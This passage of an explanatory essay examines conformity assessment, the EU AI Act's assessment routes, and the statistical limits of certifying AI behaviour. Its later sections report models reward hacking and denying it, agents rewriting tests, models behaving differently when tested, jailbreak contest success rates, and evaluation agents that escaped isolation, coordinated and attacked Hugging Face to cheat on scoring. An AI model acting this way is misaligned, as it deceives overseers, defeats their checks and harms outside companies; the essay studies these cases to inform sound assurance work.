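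Searching for unknown flaws is different, because if a second laboratory finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or just unlucky. Repeating the whole search could cost as much as the original evaluation, and a bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with the laboratory's. The authority could instead plant a few flaws in a test product and see whether the laboratory reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices. Planting flaws would measure how well laboratories find the kinds of flaw that the authority thought to plant.

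Random assignment is also harder for technical products. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do the same work, but few laboratories can attack a secure chip or test an advanced AI model. An assessor may need months to learn how a product works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year in such cases.

The trial shows convincingly that honest reporting can depend more on assessors' incentives than on who they are. I expect this to hold for laboratories too, but the improvement could be much larger or smaller.

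### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. It sold about half a million between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84% of its output, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). EU law required a notified body to assess the company's quality system, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone.

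PIP became insolvent after French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, therefore claimed €40,000 from TÜV, as Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) explains. A German appeal court rejected her claim and, according to Palmer and Campbell's *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017), considered announced visits sufficient when nothing had aroused suspicion. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. They had to do more only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. TÜV therefore had no general duty to check PIP's purchase records, which might have provided such evidence.

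French courts eventually held TÜV liable. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that France's highest civil court confirmed in May 2023 that the firm had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. In January 2026, a court in Toulon ordered it to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. It also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Keeping this arrangement is fairly consistent with the inspection rules, because the court rulings concerned how carefully TÜV had checked, not whether it had gone easy on a client. An auditor assigned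 at random could also have missed the silicone if it had announced its visits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX worked for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it does not have enough specialists to examine everything itself. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own under a general authorisation.

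The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the increase. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

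In a 2016 Boeing survey published by a House of Representatives committee, 39% of the responding employees who did this approval work reported undue pressure. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that it had deceived the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements. An independent assessor who relied on the same information could have reached the same wrong conclusions.

In December 2020, Congress reformed the system that lets manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA, but kept it in place. The FAA must now approve each employee who does this work, and managers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing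 them in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The conflict of interest is especially difficult for AI, because a few developers control both the money and the access that assessors need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, reports that assessment organisations currently rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. It argues that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, since an assessor may still fear losing the next contract. Even an assessor that takes no money from developers may soften its findings to keep its access to future models.

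In an appendix on "auditee pays" models, they warn that competition for contracts could reduce audits to a formality, as they believe happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and business customers in sensitive sectors as other possible sources of money. They do not recommend any one of these because, apart from the Gujarat trial and a few other studies, there is little evidence on how well they work.

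They think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. The certifier UL is a precedent, since it began in the 1890s by testing products such as fire doors for the American insurance industry. However, an insurer cares mainly about losses that its policies cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, and others work for organisations that assess AI, so some of them could benefit from these proposals.

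A pooled fund avoids the problem of limited cover, but someone has to set the fees. Assessors will skimp if the fees are too low, as Gujarat's auditors did. If the fees are generous and nobody checks the work, assessors can keep the extra money and do no extra work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per factory, including some of the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

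A simpler safeguard is to limit how much an assessor earns from one client. In other fields, the threshold for concern is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. There may not be enough leading developers for that, although an auditor could also take on other work.

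### Checking and disciplining the assessors

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would take up the time of scarce experts, and the developer would have to share its secrets with more people. The body would also have to be willing to punish auditors, which Common Criteria authorities have apparently been reluctant to do.

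Rotation and cooling-off periods address personal ties between auditors and clients. Rotation prevents an auditor from getting too close to a client, but each new auditor has to learn the product from scratch. A cooling-off period keeps people from moving directly between a company and its auditor, but in AI it could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

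Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful even when nobody is inspecting its work. But legal claims can be slow, as the women with PIP implants found, and liability does little to deter assessors or vendors with few assets. Brundage and colleagues worry that the threat of lawsuits, including from developers unhappy with their audit results, could make auditors refuse the riskiest systems. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that victims still have someone to sue.

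Governments can instead do the evaluations themselves. Before Common Criteria, the US National Security Agency evaluated computer systems for handling classified information. This removed the commercial conflict, but a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process. An evaluation often took two to three years, so certified products were well behind the rest of the market. Public laboratories can also come under political pressure to approve a product that the government wants to buy or promote. Some proposals for frontier AI would use federally funded research centres, which could have the same problems.

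### What an outside assessor adds

An assessor that depends on its client can still be useful if the client wants to find its mistakes. A vendor about to ship a router with a broken password check would probably be grateful to hear about it. The conflict of interest matters most when the vendor would rather not know about a problem, or when fixing it would delay a profitable product, and self-declarations are also least reliable in those cases.

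An outside assessment adds much to the vendor's own word only if the assessor can report bad results without losing the business it depends on. The assessor must also be able to examine more than the vendor chooses to show it. Someone must check its work often enough to make carelessness risky, and a regulator or buyer must act on bad results. Without these conditions, the certificate may do harm, because people trust it more than they would have trusted the vendor. TÜV's certification helped PIP sell its defective breast implants in more than 60 countries.

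## How the EU AI Act assesses high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before any high-risk AI system goes on sale, but for most of the uses it lists, the provider does the whole assessment itself. Article 43 sets out the assessment routes. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's edition.

| Kind of system | Route | Does an outside body take part? |
|---|---|---|
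| Listed uses in seven areas, including employment, education and law enforcement | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive traits or recognise emotions | Internal control or a notified body (Annex VII), as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | Depends on the standards |
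| AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

If a system fits both the last row and one of the others, the provider follows the product law. None of these procedures is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products.

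### A hiring tool checked by its provider

Suppose a firm sells software that scores job applicants on their CVs. Recruitment is a listed use and the software profiles people, so it is high-risk. Under Annex VI, the firm has to verify three things:

- Its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for matters such as design and testing, meets Article 17 of the Act.
- The technical documentation shows that the software meets the Act's requirements.
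- The way the firm designed the software, and the way it will monitor it after the sale, match the documentation.

A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains what this involves. The firm confirms that its quality system includes each of the 13 elements listed in Article 17. It then gathers the technical documents, checks that they cover every requirement, and runs trials or tests where documents alone are not enough. The people who do this must be suitably qualified, know the system, and record what they did. The guide treats the assessment as passed once the firm has finished all three checks, and nobody outside the firm has an opportunity to refuse approval.

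The firm then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, affixes the CE marking and registers the software in an EU database. The entry includes the declaration, the instructions for use and a short description of the data and logic the software uses. It does not include the technical file or the test results. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that the firm had declared conformity, but not how often the software makes mistakes. A market surveillance authority can demand the full file.

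### A face recognition system checked by a notified body

A camera system that recognises workers as they walk through a factory gate and records their attendance performs remote biometric identification, because it compares every passing face with a database. A terminal that only confirms that a worker is the person named on a badge falls outside the biometric category.

The firm can use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If none exist, or it has applied only part of a standard, it needs a notified body. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for the maker of a password manager. For the hiring tool, the AI Act requires neither a standard nor a notified body.

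The firm chooses the notified body and must declare that it has not made the same application to another, which prevents it from trying several at once. The body first assesses the firm's quality management system and then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, the body gets full access to the firm's training and testing data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the firm's own tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.

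A notified body can request access to the trained model only if it gives reasons and has first exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. If it is satisfied with the firm's evidence, it can therefore certify the system without testing it, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory always does some testing of its own.

If the training data do not meet the requirements, the firm has to retrain the system before it can apply again. If everything meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. It then audits the firm periodically, visits the premises where the firm develops the system and may run more tests.

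A firm cannot choose its assessor for a system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

### AI inside regulated products

An insulin pump that uses AI is a medical device, so its maker follows the procedure in the medical device rules. The notified body that assesses the device also checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements, with the same powers to see data, demand tests and, if necessary, inspect the model. The July amendments added assessment and continuing surveillance of the quality management system. The maker can include the AI procedures in its existing quality system for medical devices.

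Product laws differ in whether they let makers assess their own products. According to AESIA, lifts and cableways always need a notified body, whereas a toymaker can avoid one by fully applying the harmonised standards for toys. Under the amended Article 43, the maker of a toy with high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. But under the same paragraph, the presence of high-risk AI does not by itself oblige a maker to choose outside assessment. The two rules fit together awkwardly, but the likeliest reading is that the toymaker can still avoid a notified body if it applies both the toy standards and the standards or common specifications for AI.

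Machinery no longer follows this route. The amendments moved it to a group of products whose AI requirements come only from their own laws, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already protects people at least as well.

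### What the provider has to show

The requirements for high-risk systems are largely the same on every route. For the main requirements, the table shows what the technical documentation must contain and how far an assessor could check each requirement by measurement.

| Requirement | What the documentation must contain | Can an assessor measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The risk management system, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Hardly, because it is mainly a process |
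| Data | Where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Partly, for example by counting how many people of each age they include |
| Documentation | Design choices and the reasons for them, the system's architecture, computing resources | No, but an assessor can check that it is complete and matches the system |
| Human oversight | The measures people need to supervise the system and interpret its output | Partly, by watching people use it |
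| Accuracy | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, and why the chosen metrics are appropriate | Yes |
| Robustness | Metrics, test logs and signed test reports | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| Cybersecurity | The protective measures in place | Partly, by attacking the system |

Most of the assessment concerns how the provider worked. Even where a property is measurable, the Act sets no pass mark. The provider chooses the metric, explains why it suits the system and reports the result.

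For the hiring tool, the choice of metric could decide the outcome. Suppose the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of applicants, and shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. The firm could call the agreement rate 85% accuracy, but if the recruiters favoured men, the tool would score well by doing the same. The documentation must cover potentially discriminatory effects, so the firm should also report the difference in shortlisting rates. It must then decide for itself whether nine percentage points is too much or reflects a real difference in qualifications.

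If a firm trained and tested its tool on data that reflect the setting where customers will use it, the Act presumes that the tool meets the requirement for data suited to that setting. This shortcut is sensible, since a tool trained on job applications to American banks may work badly for French hospitals. However, it concerns the firm's process, and suitable data do not guarantee that the tool performs well.

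### Systems built on general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties and do not have to put their models through any of these procedures. The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements for such systems, and Article 43 covers only those systems.

If the hiring firm built its tool on another company's language model, it has to assess the whole tool, although much of the tool's behaviour comes from a model it did not train. The model's supplier must therefore agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide. This applies even to models under free, open-source licences, although suppliers of other open-source components are exempt. The firm can use the supplier's help to test its tool more thoroughly, but it does not get an independent assessment of the model.

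The July amendments set special rules for companies that develop both the model and the system. With some exceptions, including AI in regulated products, the Commission's AI Office supervises these systems, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. This arrangement reduces the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor picks its own assessor, but it will apply to few systems because most listed uses do not need third-party assessment.

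### When the Cyber Resilience Act also applies

If recruiters install the hiring tool on their computers, it will probably fall under the Cyber Resilience Act too. A system that meets that act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the firm's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. This rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Union repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. A certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption that the system meets the security requirements the certificate covers.

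The firm still has to show that it used suitable data, that the tool is accurate and robust, and that people can oversee it. These properties can receive less scrutiny than security does. For example, if a smart meter gateway contained an AI system that helped keep the electricity supply safe, an outside body would have to examine the gateway's cybersecurity. But the maker alone would judge whether the AI was accurate enough, because AI for critical infrastructure is one of the uses that follow internal control.

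### Missing standards and a later start

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its main reasons were that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment, and that keeping the old dates would have risked a large and unjustified increase in companies' costs.

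In December 2025, AESIA found no harmonised standards or common specifications that covered the Act's requirements. It said that drafting a standard usually takes about three years from the Commission's request. In July 2026, the amending regulation still described the standards as delayed. Providers of biometric systems cannot use internal control until either is available, so the shortage also increases demand for notified bodies.

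The amendments are meant to increase the number of bodies that can assess high-risk AI systems. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and their AI can submit a single application if the product law provides for one. Authorities designate each body for particular kinds of AI, using a new list of codes. One code covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

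Bodies that already assess regulated products can also check the AI requirements before they have a separate designation, if authorities have confirmed that they meet certain conditions. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The binding text sets only the application deadline, and it is unclear what a body that applied on time may do while it waits for an answer.

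Many existing systems will not need an assessment when the new dates arrive. If the hiring firm lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline, although software that changes often may not keep it for long.

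### Two trials of assessment

Because there is so little experience under the Act itself, small trials are the closest thing to evidence. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system they had rebuilt. It reads the facial expressions of someone watching an interactive film whose story changes with the viewer's emotions. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthiness, but they assessed only reliability and fairness, partly because of limited time.

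The researchers began with a copy of the installation's original model, which sorted faces into four emotions with an accuracy of 53.88%. This is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the model's average confidence was only about 27%. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4 (about 1.39) for four options. The model was giving the four emotions nearly equal probability, which the accuracy figure did not show. The original images also had no labels for age, gender or race, so the researchers could not test for fairness until they added some.

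They then built a larger model and trained it on more images. Its accuracy was 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%, and its average confidence was 78.7%. Accuracy was 3.56 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 points. They judged both gaps acceptable. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was only 45.61%. The researchers could not find more training images for this group and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

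The trial shows that self-assessment can find and fix real faults. It also shows how much the result depends on the assessor's discretion, since the developers themselves decided that poor results for older people need not prevent a pass. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because they tested the two models on different images. The new model also seems overconfident, as its average confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. The provider of such a system could not rely on self-assessment under the AI Act today, because emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, which requires a notified body when there are no harmonised standards or common specifications.

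*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the United States of an assessment by outsiders. The assessor interviews people involved with a system, from the organisation's leaders to the end users, then grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and its results. The researchers tested this on a large company's tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. They also asked six experts for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation.

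The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would probably have missed. The company had built its tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the project was feasible. The developers had not consulted the intended users enough. Those users responded poorly to the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out.

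However, the researchers did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they tested the method mainly on process. They call their evidence exploratory. The work also received funding through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment, which suggests that outside checks will remain rare where the law does not require them.

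Neither trial compared a provider's assessment of a system with an outsider's assessment of it. That comparison would provide the most useful evidence on whether the Act relies too much on providers.

### Whether providers should assess themselves

Before the Act was adopted, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, recommended third-party assessment for all high-risk systems. *Conformity Assessment and Self-Assessment*, a commentary from that period, describes the concern that providers might interpret the requirements differently and comply to varying degrees. Sceptics also doubted that self-assessment would protect consumers and their fundamental rights.

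The hiring tool supports the sceptics' case. An applicant wrongly ranked near the bottom receives an ordinary rejection and has little reason to suspect the software. Self-declaration works best when defects produce complaints, and here they may produce almost none. An employer could use the tool for years without noticing that it was rejecting good applicants, because employers never see how the people they reject would have done in the job.

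The main objections to third-party assessment concern cost and capacity. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, reports that assessment by a notified body in Spain has typically taken 6 to 12 months for a medical device and now sometimes takes 18. Spain has only one notified body for such devices. With similar delays, a hiring tool could be out of date by the time it was certified. Lawmakers have already postponed the rules, partly because the assessment system was not ready, even though only a minority of the listed uses can require a notified body.

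The Act requires a notified body to assess biometric systems when there are no standards to apply, so lawmakers evidently thought an outsider's judgement was worth having in those cases. This weakens the objection that an outside assessor would have the same trouble as the provider in deciding whether a nine-point difference between men and women was acceptable.

Limited capacity is a good reason to introduce outside checks gradually, but not to rule them out permanently. The Act lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough resources. For example, the Commission could have a notified body check a hiring tool's data and test results but let the provider assess its own quality management system. That would cost less than a full assessment and would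 still provide an independent check of results that rejected applicants cannot see.

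## Why open-ended behaviour resists certification

A laboratory can fully check a router's claim to support twelve cipher suites by testing each suite on the list. Patel argues that certification against a Protection Profile depends on lists like this. An AI component has no such list, because its developer trained it on data instead of writing out its behaviour. Even for a classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories, Patel finds it unclear what a requirement should specify or how a laboratory would test it.

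It is even harder to certify the claims people most want from the vendor of a frontier model, such as that the model "does not help with serious crime" or that it "follows the user's intent".

### Claims that nobody can list

A worried parent and a poisoner could both ask a chatbot which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed and get the same answer, so an assessor can't tell from the conversation whether the model helped with a crime. A criminal can also split a plan into twenty questions that each look harmless. If the developer made a more precise claim, such as that the model refuses 500 particular requests, a laboratory could check it, but the result would not cover any other requests.

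A user's intent is just as hard to capture in rules, because each rule closes only one loophole. If a programmer tells an AI agent to make a program's tests pass, the agent may delete the tests that fail. A rule against deleting tests would still let the agent rewrite them, or make the program recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers.

A model may understand what users want and still act against it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports cases of "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. The models did this even though they showed they knew users did not want it, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

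Assessors also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 9,000 responses each, drawn from 90 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, substantially more often than GPT-OSS. The gap between the two models' failure rates therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a safety failure.

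Ordinary products have open-ended requirements too, such as the Cyber Resilience Act's "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. But most of a router's Security Target consists of specific claims, and searching for unknown flaws is one task among several. With a general-purpose model, most of what customers and the public care about is open-ended.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the developer has settled on a definition of failure and the assessor can recognise every failure. If the model fails in a proportion p of uses, the chance that n independent tests, drawn at random from real use, all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

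(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. The table applies this "rule of three" to a model with ten million uses a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 173 | About 58,000 |
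| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 30 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | One every ten days |

The true failure rate could be below the bound, or even zero. But a vendor that claims a rate below one in 100 million after 10,000 clean tests would need 30,000 times as many to support the claim. If an automated grader detects only half of the failures, the required number of tests doubles.

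Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. This seems fairer than dismissing benchmarks altogether.

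Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team's method works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative. A real assessor would have to know how often the method works on unsafe models, and for catastrophic behaviour there may be few known examples to practise on.

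### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average. The first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000 units at once.

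An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so machine time is less of an obstacle, but judging the results is harder. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an output can take longer than producing it. This is especially true when the output is a long legal memo rather than a rudder angle.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer with no other knowledge, they calculated that a program that has run cleanly for t₀ hours will run for another t hours without failing with probability

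t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 1% chance of running another 99,000. Any claim of much higher reliability must rest on something other than the test.

Regulators do certify aircraft software, and some complex systems have proved extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But that record came from years of use, so it was not available when the switches were new. Littlewood and Strigini relied on simple designs and small changes to proven designs for confidence before use. A large neural network is not simple, and its developer does not choose most of the differences between one trained model and the next.

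### When the tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three works only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive after release. Attackers instead search for an input that works, then reuse and share it. Ordinary users might trigger a certain failure once in 100 million conversations, but after somebody posts the right prompt online, it could happen thousands of times a day.

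Attackers can also keep trying. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. If each attempt independently had this chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

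Published results may not show how many attempts the testers made. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines the near-zero failure counts that developers report. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result is a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report is based on 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. A reported failure rate of 0% means little unless the developer also states how many tests it ran and how it chose them.

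*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models failed about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and that a model could fail on one run of a prompt and not on another. Testers therefore need to repeat prompts, but repetition does not solve the problem. Testers who run each of 100 prompts 100 times learn a lot about those prompts and much less about the millions of other things people will ask.

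New uses can cause problems even when nobody intends harm. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. If a developer tests a model as a chat assistant and a hospital then connects it to its appointment system, the developer's good test results come from a different kind of use and don't show how reliable the model will be at the hospital.

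Agents are also hard to certify because their tasks can take many steps, and each step adds risk. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in a 200-step task is about 18%. Testers who check only single steps will therefore greatly underestimate the risk to users.

When a dangerous task requires a long chain of successes, the risk also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an agent must pass four milestones to complete a cyberattack, has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt, and can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is nearly 2%.

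*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. The assessor wants to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The test results support this conclusion for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in the real world than from the starting positions the testers prepared, which the tests cannot confirm.

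### How much the result depends on the test

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, including one for cheating. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

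Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had published a different test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 11%, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Gemini scored 75% and Grok 78%, although the article does not specify the versions. Claude cheated much less than Gemini and Grok in both tests, which is useful to someone choosing between models, but the tests do not provide a rate that a vendor could put on a certificate.

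Small changes to a test can alter its results. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a 2025 study with four scenarios, found that the results were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The US standards agency NIST warns that its figures on cheating by models reflect what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

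Cheating also distorts tests of ability, because a model that finds a shortcut may appear to have a skill it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

A low rate of cheating may still be too high for an agent that works all day. If an agent has 50 chances to cheat each day and takes 0.8% of them, it cheats about once every two and a half days. For this reason, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate "very close to 0%" in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. No test with 25 scenarios could establish such a rate, as the rule of three shows.

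### An attack that nobody had specified

In July 2026, OpenAI started an evaluation in which tens of thousands of AI agents worked on hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

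A general rule against attacking other companies would have covered this behaviour, but such a rule does not specify what an assessor should test. A tester who examined one agent at a time would have missed the cooperation, which let the agents do things none could have done alone. Isolation was an assumption about the agents' surroundings, like the assumption of friendly users in the Windows 2000 evaluation, and the agents' own actions made that assumption false.

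The evaluation was unusual because it gave agents hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible, and included an especially persistent model that OpenAI used internally. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work. Developers can now add unauthorised cooperation to their tests, and probably should, but they learned to look for it from an attack on a real company.

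### What the vendor hides and what nobody knows

A vendor's claim about its model can be wrong because the vendor is hiding a problem or because nobody has found it. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results, or whether its results apply beyond the tests.

Outside assessors with access to internal records and staff can do a lot to counter concealment, because they can compare what a company published with what it found. At the highest audit level that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors could rule out significant deception. Penalties for false declarations also help.

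A vendor's honest ignorance is harder to fix. An independent assessor who receives 10,000 clean test results faces the same 3/n bound as the vendor. Outsiders still help because they try different things, as the thousands of successful attacks in Gray Swan's contest show, but they cannot know when they have tried enough.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received over a thousand full transcripts, and this access allowed them to explain much of what the agents had done and why. But they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable, and their data did not capture all of the agents' communication. All this effort went into understanding one incident that had already happened, whereas an assessor has to look for possible incidents before release.

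### Limits on ability and layers of protection

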